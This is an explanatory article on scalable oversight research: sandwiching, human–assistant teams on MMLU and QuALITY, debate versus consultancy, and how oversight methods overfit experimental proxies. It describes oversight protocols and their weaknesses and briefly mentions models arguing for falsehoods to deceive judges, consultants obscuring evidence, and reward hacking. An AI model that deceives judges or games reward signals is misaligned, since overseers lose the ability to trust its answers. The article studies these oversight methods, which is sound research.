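# Overfitting Oversight Methods to Experimental Proxies

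## What it means for an oversight method to overfit its test setting

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot reliably check without help. For example, a person who cannot program may have to approve software that a model wrote, or a programmer may have to review a million lines of it. Many proposed solutions are oversight protocols, fixed procedures in which a weaker judge (a person or a model) uses AI help to evaluate a stronger model. In debate, one of the best-known protocols, two models argue for competing answers and the judge decides between them.

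In statistics, a model overfits when it matches accidental features of the data used to build it and then does worse on new data. Something similar can happen when researchers develop an oversight method. They try a version, look at the score, change something and try again. Eventually the score is good, but part of it may come from luck or from peculiarities of the experiment that will be missing when someone uses the method in practice.

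### Why researchers work with stand-ins

Researchers cannot test an oversight method on the superhuman models it is meant to supervise. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that systems that broadly exceed human abilities did not exist yet, and that the models of the day differed in many ways from the ones that will need this kind of supervision. That obstacle shrinks as models improve, but a second one remains. Researchers need correct labels to score a method, and Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) noted in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that nobody will have such labels for tasks that a superhuman model solves and humans cannot evaluate. *Testbed evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that some behaviour is too dangerous to observe in real use, so developers have to look for it in test environments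 where a model cannot do serious harm.

Researchers test oversight methods on an experimental proxy, which consists of a dataset, a model that plays the powerful AI, people or weaker models that play the supervisor, and usually an artificial handicap that keeps the supervisor ignorant, such as a five-minute limit on reading a story that takes at least fifteen minutes. The experimenters know the right answers and withhold them from the supervisor. They choose each part of this setup, and different choices might have favoured a different method.

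### Sandwiching and its two loops

Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a design for such experiments called sandwiching. The model's ability at some task falls between that of two groups of people, non-experts and experts. In one example, the model writes short functions, the experts are software engineers, and the non-experts cannot code. In another, the model translates between English and French for people who barely know one of the languages or who own only a dictionary. The challenge is to find a way for the non-experts to get the model to perform as well as it does when experts train it.

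*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Irving and Askell anticipated the idea in 2019, and it is still in use. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to users who want a piece of software but lack the expertise to specify it fully or verify the result. The paper measures success by how close non-expert supervision comes to what expert supervision would achieve.

Bowman and colleagues divide a full sandwiching programme into two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts try repeatedly to get reliable work out of the model. They have no ground truth and may not consult the experts or anything the experts have written. Once the non-experts are convinced that they have succeeded, and not before, the experts compare the result with what the model does under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers use the experts' verdict to revise the oversight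 strategy, then send non-experts through the inner loop again.

Overfitting happens through the outer loop. The experts never speak to the non-experts, but the researchers keep the versions of the protocol that did best in the experts' evaluation, so each revision adds a little of the experts' knowledge to the protocol. After fifty revisions, the protocol may contain a good deal of expert knowledge, even though its purpose is to make experts unnecessary. Real use of the method will have no outer loop, and Bowman and colleagues say explicitly that the technique must eventually let people carry out the inner loop correctly "on the first attempt", with no grounded feedback from outside it.

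Without the outer loop, researchers couldn't learn which protocols work. The risk depends on how often they repeat the loop and whether they hold anything back for a final check. Repeating it has become easier. Cotra's design needs experts, but Bowman and colleagues did without them in their first experiment by using multiple-choice questions with known answers. In that experiment, people with an AI assistant outscored both the assistant and their own unaided efforts. Burns and colleagues did without both experts and human supervisors. In their weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from labels that a weaker model produced, in the hope that it will outperform the weaker one. They reasonably count fast feedback loops among the advantages of the set-up, but a fast loop also allows many more looks at the ground truth. In a footnote, they report that they evaluated against it many times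 while iterating on methods. They also report that they held out GPT-4, their largest model, and about half of their language tasks throughout the project. This gave them a held-out test, which is an evaluation on data, judges or models that played no part in developing the method.

### Why a gain may not carry over

Suppose a protocol beats its baseline by eight points in one experiment and by nothing in the next. The researchers may have picked a lucky version. Every score on a finite test contains random error, and the highest-scoring of many versions tends to have benefited from that error. Adaptive overfitting occurs when researchers choose or change methods after seeing results on the same test data, and the scores come out too high as a result.

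Alternatively, the method may rely on a quirk, a feature of the proxy that helps the method succeed but may be absent from the real problem. Burns and colleagues worry about a quirk in their own set-up, which they call pretraining leakage. Their strong models had already read a great deal of human text, very likely including questions similar to some of those in the tests, so the knowledge that the weak labels were supposed to draw out may have been unusually easy to reach. A gain that depends on a quirk is real inside the proxy, and a test with a million questions would confirm it. A method can rely on a quirk even if researchers never tuned it, but tuning makes this more likely because versions that exploit the quirk score higher and researchers keep them.

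A method may also do worse in a new setting because the setting differs in a way that nobody tuned to and that would have hurt almost any method. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, studied weak-to-strong training of reward models, which score responses according to human preferences. They trained on one dataset of preferences and tested on others meant to capture the same broad quality, such as helpfulness. With the plainest training method, the strong students scored on average 1.01 points below a ceiling set by training on correct labels when tested on the familiar dataset, and 6.37 points below it when tested on an unfamiliar one. Models trained on correct labels also transferred poorly, and Le and colleagues attribute only 1.15 of the 6.37 points to the weak supervision, so most of the gap is not evidence of overfitting to one dataset's weak labels. The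 results also varied widely with the choice of new dataset. One student trained on UltraFeedback beat its weak teacher by 1.74 points on held-out examples from that dataset, by 5.79 points on a second dataset and by 0.6 on a third, so someone who had tested only on the third would have reported a failure.

Testing on a fresh sample from the same dataset can only detect a method that scored best by chance. The new questions bring new random errors, which are no more likely to favor that method than any other. But the fresh sample shares any quirk that runs through the dataset, so it is no closer to the real problem than the original sample was.

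Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, wrote a version of this distinction as an equation. Call a model's error rate on the old test set L(S) and on a new one L(S′), and call its error rates over the whole populations behind the two test sets L(D) and L(D′). Then:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

L(S) − L(D) is the adaptivity gap, the difference between the model's error on the old test set and its true error. Tuning on that set can widen this gap. L(D) − L(D′) is the distribution gap, the difference in error due to systematic differences between the two populations. L(D′) − L(S′) is ordinary sampling error on the new test set. Reliance on a quirk and a plain difference between settings both contribute to the distribution gap, so the equation cannot separate them. Separating them requires changing the suspected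 quirk while keeping everything else the same.

Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Researchers had competed on the original test images for almost ten years and commonly tuned on them directly, so the team had good reason to expect a large adaptivity gap, meaning a loss of accuracy on new images caused by that tuning. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, which they attributed to the new images being slightly harder. If tuning had caused the fall, the later, more heavily tuned models should have gained little on the new images. Instead, each point of improvement on the old images went with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. When the team kept only the easiest candidate images, they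 recovered the old ImageNet accuracies almost exactly.

This is the best argument against worrying too much about repeated testing, but it comes from test sets of many thousands of images, and oversight experiments are often far smaller.

### The size of the selection effect

Suppose twenty variants of a protocol all have a true accuracy of 70%, and each is tested on 100 questions. The measured accuracy of any one variant has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100), or about 4.6 points. The highest of twenty independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring variant will score about 78.6%, which is 8.6 points above its true accuracy by chance. With 1,000 questions, the standard deviation drops to about 1.45 points and the gap to 2.7.

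The number of variants matters less than one might think. A hundred variants instead of twenty would raise the 100-question figure to about 11.5 points. The number of questions matters more, and 100 is a realistic one: Bowman and colleagues collected their participants' answers on samples of 100 questions, because careful human work is slow. (They were trying out one simple protocol and did not pick a winner from twenty, so the 8.6 points do not apply to their result.)

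The calculation assumes that the variants err independently, but in practice they mostly do not, because researchers test them all on the same questions. A question that is hard for one variant is usually hard for the others. If the sample happens to be easy, every score rises together and no variant gains an advantage. Luck affects the ranking only through the part of the error that differs between variants. If the errors of any two variants have a correlation of 0.5, the winner's expected gain from luck is multiplied by √0.5, which brings it down to about 6.1 points on 100 questions and 1.9 on 1,000. Near-copies of one prompt would correlate more strongly and reduce it further. Real variants also differ in merit, so some of a winner's lead is usually real. Researchers can reduce the remaining effect of luck with remedies such as larger tests or data that they open only once.

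### Performance gap recovered

A couple of points may sound harmless. They look bigger on the scale that weak-to-strong research uses. Burns and colleagues compare three models: the weak teacher, the strong student that learns from the teacher's labels, and a ceiling, which is the same strong model after training on ground truth. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance from teacher to ceiling that the student covers:

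PGR = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 65%, the ceiling 75% and the student 70%, PGR is 5 ÷ 10, or 0.5. A student no better than its teacher gets 0, and one that reaches the ceiling gets 1. If the student was chosen as the highest scorer among twenty equally accurate variants on 1,000 questions, it appears to score 72.7%, which raises PGR to 0.77. Selection luck has added 0.27, so a method that recovers half of the gap appears to recover more than three quarters. On a 5-point gap, the same luck would add 0.54.

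A PGR is hard to interpret without the three accuracies used to compute it. Le and colleagues report one PGR of 1,537.5%, in a case where the gains they list imply that teacher and ceiling were less than a tenth of a point apart. Sometimes the gap is negative, which makes the PGR meaningless. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) includes a weak model that scored 89.4% on a commonsense test where the supposed ceiling reached 89.1%.

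Burns and colleagues also measured how much a small leak of ground truth can improve results. A student's training normally stops without reference to the correct labels, but they used those labels to choose the best stopping point, which they call cheating. On the language tasks, this raised PGR by 15 percentage points compared with the end of training, and by 10 compared with a stopping rule that used only the weak labels. Most of that gain is presumably real, because students do get worse as they start to copy their teacher's mistakes. Some of it may be luck, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge in a note, because the best point in a noisy series of measurements tends to look better than it was.

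### Three questions for each case

To decide whether a method has overfitted its proxy, it helps to ask:

1. Did researchers select or tune the method on the proxy?
2. Does its gain depend on an identifiable quirk?
3. Does the gain disappear when someone removes the quirk?

There is often little evidence for answering the first question, because few papers report how many versions their authors tried. Burns and colleagues are more candid than most in a footnote. Answering the second requires identifying a particular feature of the proxy and explaining how the method benefits from it. Showing that the proxy is artificial is not enough, because every proxy is.

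Third, the gain is the method's lead over a baseline on the same test, and it can persist even when raw scores fall steeply. Every image classifier that Recht and colleagues tested did worse on the new images, but the better classifiers stayed ahead.

It is difficult to remove a quirk from a test setting without changing other things. To study pretraining leakage, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old classifier, to supervise a stronger model on image recognition. The stronger model's pretraining had included no class labels, and it still performed much better than AlexNet, so weak-to-strong gains do not require leakage. But the experiment also changed the task and the models, so it is still unknown how much of the gain on language tasks came from leakage.

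Failure to transfer does not by itself prove overfitting. When a tuned method fails on a new dataset and nobody can point to a quirk that explains it, the sensible next step is to do what Le and colleagues did and measure how much the performance of a model trained on correct labels drops under the same change of dataset.

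## Human teams with an AI assistant on exam questions

Bowman and colleagues tried sandwiching with about the simplest oversight protocol possible. They gave people hard multiple-choice questions and let them chat with an AI assistant however they liked. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter language model trained on human feedback to be helpful in conversation.

One set of questions came from MMLU, a collection drawn largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. Many of these questions need specialist knowledge. The other set came from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories about 5,000 words long. The assistant had access to the full story, while the participants had five minutes to skim it, question the assistant and answer. Five people worked on each task, and the published results cover four of them. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant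 and then a different 100 alone.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant, best automated method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The best automated method generated twenty pieces of reasoning for each question and kept the one that a model of human preferences scored highest. People with the assistant outscored this method by about ten points on both tasks.

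A lead of that size is unlikely to be luck. If the four people had all got the same questions right, their average on 100 questions would have a standard deviation of about 4.3 points, or less if their mistakes differed. The lead is more than twice that, and it appeared on both tasks.

### Answers, outliers and validation data

Bowman and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after each question so that people could tell which ways of questioning the assistant worked and would try more of them. They thought the questions were too varied for anyone to learn facts that would help with later ones. They looked for a learning effect by comparing the first and second halves of the assisted work. Five of the eight people improved, and the average improvement was 0.7%.

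That is reassuring, but the check is weak. Each half contained only 50 questions per person, so the average change across eight people would have a standard deviation of roughly three points even if their errors were independent. The check could easily miss a real improvement of a few points. Learning about the subject matter is the lesser concern, because the unaided questions came second and any such learning would have raised the unaided scores. Learning how to handle this particular assistant could help only the assisted scores. Participants did learn this on MMLU, where they came to trust the assistant's facts and distrust its arithmetic. They also knew some of it from the start, because the instructions included a warning that the assistant was reluctant to contradict itself and a tip from earlier participants about asking precise questions.

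The inner loop of sandwiching does not allow participants to see the correct answers. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that revealing the answers removes one of the main difficulties, deciding for oneself when a method is reliable enough to use. They planned to have later participants practise on a different task.

The researchers also removed one high scorer from each group. Without help, the person removed from the MMLU group scored 84%, while the others averaged 57%. In the QuALITY group, the person removed scored 89% and the others averaged 49%. Both had beaten the assistant's best result on their own, so they did not fit a design that requires participants to know less than the model. The researchers could not entirely rule out cheating, but thought that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

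Including them would have raised the unaided averages to about 62.6% and 56.7%. Excluding them probably doesn't inflate the assisted participants' lead over the assistant alone, because people who score that well unaided would most likely have raised the assisted average too. Bowman and colleagues call the exclusion a real but unavoidable selection effect, and note that it makes it harder to see cases where assistance fails to help.

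Finally, all the questions came from the datasets' validation sets, which researchers use for development. The team had done a lot of piloting and talked at length with the participants, and researchers in the field are not supposed to read test questions, so using validation questions kept the test sets clean for other people. But it also meant the team never reported a score on questions from outside the data they had been working with. This probably made little difference, since they used a single simple protocol and a random sample of questions.

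Bowman and colleagues do not think their results show that chatting with a model would be enough to supervise more capable systems. They point out that multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so the assistant had in effect been trained on the task to some extent. They also found that when the four participants' combined vote on an MMLU question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

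In one transcript, the question asked which style of leadership got the most work out of the subjects of a 1939 psychology experiment. The participant put separate true-or-false questions to the assistant, each in a new conversation, which is a sensible way to catch a model contradicting itself. But the assistant wrongly favoured democratic or participative leadership in one conversation after another, and cross-examination does little to expose a mistake that a model makes consistently. The participant chose "democratic" instead of the correct answer, "authoritarian".

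### The answer-or-defer strategy

The participants thought that cross-examining the assistant had helped them. When Gabriel Recchia and six colleagues went back to the transcripts for *Confirmation bias*, they found that people had sent more messages on questions they got wrong. On MMLU, the average was 4.52 messages for right answers and 5.60 for wrong ones, and people did best on questions where they sent none. They were also less likely to be right if they had reset the conversation, although resetting was the main tool for cross-examination. Bowman and colleagues' replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern, with averages of 3.61 messages for right answers and 5.80 for wrong ones, according to the extended version of *Confirmation bias*.

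Recchia and his colleagues suggest that people may often have answered questions themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the assistant's answer when they didn't. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the assistant alone, even if no one catches a mistake by the assistant.

On MMLU, the participants scored 57% alone, and the assistant also scored 57% when asked directly. Each question has four options, so someone who knows the answers to 43 questions out of 100 and guesses blindly on the other 57 will get about 14 of those right, for a total of 57. If that person instead copies the assistant on those 57 questions, and the assistant is equally accurate on questions the person can and can't answer, it will get about 33 of them right. The total is then 76%, close to the 75.4% that the real participants scored with the assistant.

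The match is partly a coincidence. Real people have partial knowledge and are sometimes wrong about what they know. The assistant probably did better on questions people also found easy, which would lower the combined score. Still, the calculation shows the strategy could produce a gain as large as the one observed.

It also shows where the gain comes from. Let *k* be the share of questions the person knows, and *b* the assistant's accuracy on those questions. On everything else, the team gives the assistant's answer, so the two scores can differ only on the questions the person knows:

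team's accuracy − assistant's accuracy = *k*(1 − *b*)

With *k* = 0.43 and *b* = 0.57, the lead is about 18 points. It falls to 4.3 points if the assistant's accuracy on the questions the person knows rises to 90%, and to 0.4 points at 99%. Once the assistant correctly answers every question the person knows, the lead is zero, however many mistakes the assistant still makes on harder questions. The person accepts all of those mistakes, which are the ones scalable oversight is supposed to catch.

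The evidence that people used this strategy is indirect. Nobody assigned people to have short or long conversations, and a hard question may lead to both a longer conversation and a wrong answer, so careful cross-examiners could have produced the same pattern. Recchia and his colleagues therefore claim only that the strategy likely contributed to the result.

The pattern did not appear on QuALITY. In the extended version, participants averaged 4.53 messages before a right answer and 4.54 before a wrong one, and there was no significant difference in the replication either. This makes sense, because people could not already know the answers to questions about a story they had not read. But they did as well with the assistant on QuALITY as on MMLU, so something else must explain that gain. A plausible explanation is that they checked the assistant's answers against the story. In their notes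 to Bowman and colleagues, participants described asking the assistant for a quotation that supported its answer and then searching the story for it. This is a check on the model, but it requires a text to search.

### Tests with less prior knowledge

Recchia and his colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that participants were unlikely to know the answers to. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, a constructed language that few people can read. Each question had two options, and the researchers selected the questions so that the model answered exactly 75% of them correctly.

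In the preliminary experiment, 192 people answered four questions each while chatting with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They received guidance much like that of Bowman and colleagues, including the cross-examination tips. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both options before they began. The extended version of *Confirmation bias* reports that participants got 55% right on their own. Someone who knew one answer in ten and guessed the rest would get the same score on two-option questions, so by the formula above, even perfect use of answer-or-defer would have put participants only 2.5 points ahead of the model.

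In *Confirmation bias*, people who only chatted with the model scored 69%, significantly below the model's own 75%. Those who had also read arguments for both sides scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model. The earlier link between short conversations and right answers did not recur.

Cross-examination sometimes helped, though. The model's original answer was wrong on 192 of the participants' questions, and they got 72 of those right. Recchia and his colleagues read all 72 conversations. In 20 of them, the model had changed its mind and argued for the right answer. In 40, the person had drawn out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several lines of questioning, or both. But the participants' overall accuracy of 71% implies that they also failed to accept about 100 of the 576 answers that the model had got right, so their scepticism lost them more correct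 answers than it gained.

The main experiment gave people more time and better resources. The team registered its hypotheses and analysis in advance and recruited 106 British freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, and then spent about twenty minutes researching it online without AI. Half of the freelancers also received six questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those who had this help got 73% right and those who didn't got 74%, which was not a significant difference.

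Doing research tended to make people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. When they found no evidence against the answer, many took that as support for it. One participant who had been misled wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." But people moved towards GPT-4's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right, so the research was somewhat informative.

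Recchia and his colleagues attribute the growing confidence in wrong answers to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits what one already believes. This is reasonable, but the easily found information on the questions GPT-4 got wrong may also have been misleading. A comparison with people who never saw GPT-4's answer would help distinguish these explanations. The team recruited ten such people, who used only web search and averaged 73%, the same as the group with the most help. Two of them outscored all 106 people in the main experiment. This group was too small to support firm conclusions and was not part of the registered plan.

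The null result has limits too. The experiment had a good chance of detecting an improvement of about eight points, but it could have missed a smaller one. The assistance was also mediocre. On the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested lines of research were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The researchers say in the abstract that their null results are little evidence about scalable oversight in general, since they tested only simple protocols.

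### Did the result overfit?

Bowman and colleagues adapted their procedure to the proxy to some extent. They gave participants tips from pilot runs, let them learn from the correct answers, and removed the high scorers after seeing their results. But they were testing a deliberately simple baseline, and there is no sign that they tried many versions until one succeeded, so adaptive overfitting probably accounts for a small part of the ten-point lead.

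The whole gain on MMLU could come from the participants and the assistant knowing different things, which will matter less as models learn more of what people know. No comparable quirk of the experiment explains the gain on QuALITY.

When Recchia and his colleagues used questions that people knew little about, the advantage over the model disappeared, as the explanation predicts. But they also changed the model, the participants, the subjects and the number of options, so their experiments do not isolate the effect of the quirk. A cleaner test would keep MMLU and the original assistant, ask people for their own answer and confidence first, and measure how much talking with the assistant helps on the questions where they were guessing. If people still beat the assistant on those questions, they must be doing more than answering what they know and deferring on the rest.

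## Debate about passages the judge cannot read

In Bowman and colleagues' QuALITY experiment, participants could search the story for the quotations the assistant gave them. Debate researchers have often used the same stories without letting the judge read them. This creates an information asymmetry, meaning that the debaters know more than the judge because the experimenters let them see more. A typical experiment has five steps.

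1. The researchers take a question about a story and keep two of its four options, the correct one and a plausible wrong one.
2. Two debaters, usually copies of the same language model, read the whole story. Each must argue for one option, so one of them has to defend the wrong answer.
3. The debaters put tags around any words they quote. A simple program searches the story for those words and labels each quotation as verified or unverified.
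4. The judge reads the question, the options and the arguments, and chooses an answer.
5. The researchers compare the choice with the ground truth. They also measure how often the judge is right without a debate, and sometimes how often it is right with the whole story to read.

A judge who cannot see the story needs the quotation check to tell real passages from invented ones. A debater can still quote selectively, but the opponent can reply with the sentence the first debater left out. This suits QuALITY because the evidence is somewhere in the text, and a short passage may be enough to settle the question.

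A judge who lacks skill rather than information has no close equivalent to quote verification. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether line 12 of a mathematical proof follows from line 11. The judge can already see every line, so confirming that a debater quoted line 12 accurately doesn't help. Software that checks formal proofs or runs test cases can settle some such disputes, but only for tasks that someone has already specified precisely.

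### Results on QuALITY

Alicia Parrish and colleagues published the first two experiments in 2022, with people as both debaters and judges. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, each side made one argument. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* added a second round of counter-arguments. Neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy, but judges in the single-turn experiment did better when they simply received excerpts that other people had selected from the story.

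Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, used the quotation check and replaced the people with versions of Claude 2, a language model made by Anthropic. Each debater wrote a single opening argument without seeing the other's. On 500 questions kept out of training, a judge that read the arguments was right 73.1% of the time, and one that saw only the question and options was right 67.2%. After 50 steps of training, the figures were 77.7% and 67.0%. That is a clear gain, but it can't have come from the debaters exposing flaws in each other's arguments.

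*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) returned to human debaters and compared debate with a baseline called consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer and the judge asks questions. The assigned answer was wrong half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. According to a summary in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the mistakes in consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent has an incentive to quote that evidence. Debate stopped helping when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

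Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) then got debate to work with language models, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Model judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, compared with 48% when they saw only the question and answer options. For human judges, the figures were 88% and 60%.

These gains are large, but the quotations seem to have produced most of them. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) points out that Khan and colleagues' judges did better with the quotations alone than with the quotations and arguments together. Extra rounds of debate made no difference, which may mean there was little to gain from finding flaws in an opponent's case. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) adds that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see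 the passage. Debate may have helped judges mainly by finding the right sentences for them, much as the human-selected excerpts did in 2022.

### Nine tasks, with and without hidden text

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate still helps when the judge lacks something other than a text. They converted nine datasets into two-option questions and sampled 128 from each.

Three of the tasks had hidden text: QuALITY; a set of questions about Wikipedia articles; and a version of GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, in which the debaters could read an expert's explanation of the correct answer. Five had no hidden text: MMLU and the ordinary version of GPQA, along with a logic task, questions that tempt models into repeating common falsehoods, and grade-school mathematics problems with solutions written as code. The ninth task combined text with images, which everyone could see.

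Gemini Pro 1.5, a Google model, served as the debaters and consultants. Four models served as judges, ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5. The table compares debate with having the same judge answer alone, without the hidden text.

| Judge | Tasks with hidden text | Text tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
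| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters, so debate had no difference in ability to make up for. Even for the two informative judges, the benefit was small or absent when nothing was hidden. If debate had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 4% of the time (p = 0.037), and with four judges to compare, one such result is weak evidence. The difference on the image task was not significant either.

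On the tasks with hidden text, every judge did best when it could read the article. Even a weak model did better with the article than with a debate about it between two stronger models.

The team also read 24 debates in which its strongest judge had chosen wrongly. The twelve from the logic task illustrate a gap in skill, since the judge had made a logical error of its own in eleven of them. The honest debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge failed to use that information. Unlike a verified quotation, which a judge can accept without any skill, a logical objection helps only a judge that can follow it.

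In defence of debate, Kenton and colleagues suggest that some training might improve the judges, because developers fine-tune models to answer questions directly and few models have practised judging debates. They also tested debate only as a way of getting answers, whereas its proponents mainly want to use it for training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) have since trained a model through debates about mathematics in which nothing was hidden from the judge. Its best accuracy was about two points higher than that of a model trained with a judge but no opponent.

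### A consultant who is wrong half the time

Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, including those with nothing hidden. This is weaker evidence that debate transfers than it appears, because it depends on a second quirk of the experiment. The experimenters made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%, however much information the model had. Real assistants are not wrong half the time. In open consultancy, which Fabien Roger proposed in 2024, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' study were in much the same position as a judge in open consultancy, because they chatted with an assistant that was free to give its own answer.

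The difference can be large. Let *a* be the chance that the judge accepts the consultant's answer when it is right, *c* the chance that the judge accepts it when it is wrong, and *q* how often the consultant is right. Then:

judge's accuracy = *qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*)

A rather trusting judge might accept the consultant's answer 90% of the time when it is right (*a* = 0.9) and 70% of the time when it is wrong (*c* = 0.7). In assigned consultancy, the consultant argues for the right answer half the time (*q* = 0.5), so this judge scores 60%. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses its own answer. Kenton and colleagues' consultant chose correctly on 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden, and with *q* = 0.84 the same judge scores about 80%. A debate protocol that gets the judge to 70% would therefore score ten points above assigned consultancy but about ten points below open consultancy.

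Assigned consultancy also gets worse as models improve. According to the extended version of *Confirmation bias*, Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more with stronger consultants and so became less accurate. Debate's lead over assigned consultancy could therefore grow as models get stronger, even if debate itself did not improve.

Kenton and colleagues intended this design to simulate a worst case of training on human feedback, in which people cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. *Confirmation bias* adds that it gives researchers as many wrong answers to study as right ones. But Kenton and colleagues also call it a weak baseline, and they tested the alternative by going back to their transcripts and keeping only the consultancies in which the model had happened to argue for the answer it would have chosen itself.

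Debate's lead disappeared. On the hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did worse with debate. Because the models, questions and transcripts were the same as before, this shows unusually clearly that debate's earlier lead depended on a quirk of the experiment.

Judges were, however, much better at rejecting the stronger model's wrong answers in debate than in open consultancy, where they were about as easily convinced when the consultant was wrong as when it was right. They were also somewhat worse at accepting the model's right answers in debate, and because the model was usually right, overall accuracy was no higher. Someone using the judge's verdicts to train the model might still prefer debate, because rewarding a model's mistakes teaches it to repeat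 them.

### Scoring the incentive to be truthful

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for comparing debate with consultancy. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a side on some grade-school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore score over 90% and beat most of the serious protocols, although it involves no oversight.

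This is also a problem when open consultancy is the baseline. Its accuracy depends on how honest and knowledgeable current models are, and a future model might choose its answers for other reasons. Assigned consultancy doesn't rely on the model's honesty, but the experimenter then decides how often the consultant argues for a wrong answer.

Sudhir and colleagues propose to measure how much better a model does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. They call this the agent score difference:

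ASD = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

Here *p*(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer after a model has argued for it, and *p*(false) is the probability it gives the false answer after a model has argued for that one. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. OpenTrust scores zero because the judge believes the model completely in both cases, so the model gains nothing by being truthful. Calculating the ASD doesn't require an assumption about how often the model will lie.

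Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 of the mathematics problems, using a variant of the ASD that runs from −2 to 2. GPT-4o mini was the judge, and several stronger models argued, some of them with a calculator that the judge did not have. The four versions of debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, the four versions of consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37, and the judge with no help scored 1.24. Consultancy therefore did harm, which accounts for most of debate's lead over it. Debate's advantage over the unaided judge was less than 0.2, and Sudhir and colleagues describe the experiment as small and demonstrative.

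The ASD does not solve the problem of hidden text. When two copies of a model debate and make their arguments simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater is called the agent, so the ASD becomes another measure of the judge's accuracy. Quotations that raise accuracy on QuALITY will also raise the ASD. The ASD also rests on the assumption that a model told to argue for a falsehood behaves like one that wants to deceive, which Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

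### Newer experiments

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and his colleagues wrote that they knew of no published test in which an oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant. They used a fairly mild form of open consultancy, in which the judge still decides whether to believe the model. Roger originally proposed training the consultant and then simply trusting it, which would be harder to beat.

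Elasky and colleagues come closest to changing this. They had a stronger model write a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker model, which could see everything, judge whether it was correct. In open consultancy, the first model also argued for its solution. In debate, a critic could agree or disagree with it. They scored the judges with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

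Debate beat open consultancy for three of the five pairs of models, by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points. For the other two, the differences were 1.4 and −0.2 points, neither significant. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling good solutions from bad ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. For example, the critic might supply an input on which the program fails, and the judge can work through it. Such an input partly serves the purpose of a verified quotation on QuALITY, since it gives a weaker judge something small to check.

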